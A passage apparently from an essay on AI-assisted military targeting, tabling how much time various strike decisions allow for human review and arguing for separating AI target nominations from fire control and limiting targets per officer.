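An arms race makes unilateral restraint harder to defend politically, because a commander who loses a battle while waiting for approval will face harder questions than one who fired too soon. That pressure is strongest where delay puts a force at a real disadvantage, but most decisions with grave consequences for civilians can be delayed without one.

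### Which decisions can wait

The times in the table are rough, and a particular battle may allow more or less.

| Decision | Time available | Where a person can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on a fixed building | Hours or days | At every step, with independent evidence |
| Strike on a parked vehicle | Minutes to hours | At identification and approval |
| Return fire at a gun that has just fired | One or two minutes | In advance, by approving an area and a type of target |
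| Drone attack after the link fails | About 20 seconds | When the pilot marks the target, or until impact over a fibre |
| Interception of a missile | Seconds to a minute | When the captain switches on automatic fire |

Full separation is practical when the target is a fixed building. An officer could receive the AI's nomination on one system, check the site against the protected list and a recent photograph from another source, and type the coordinates into fire control with a check character. If the typing takes a minute and the checks take an hour, 20 such targets a day would keep about three people busy. The Belgrade and Kunduz attacks both hit fixed buildings, and the Belgrade strike was planned, with days available for checks.

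For a parked vehicle, the digital link is probably worth keeping because it prevents copying errors and gives the analyst more time for identification. Limiting the number of targets per person is a more useful safeguard in this case than removing the link, since an officer with 72 seconds for each target will approve most of what the screen shows. An army that wants to make 1,000 decisions an hour and properly review each one would need some of the staff that Maven made unnecessary.
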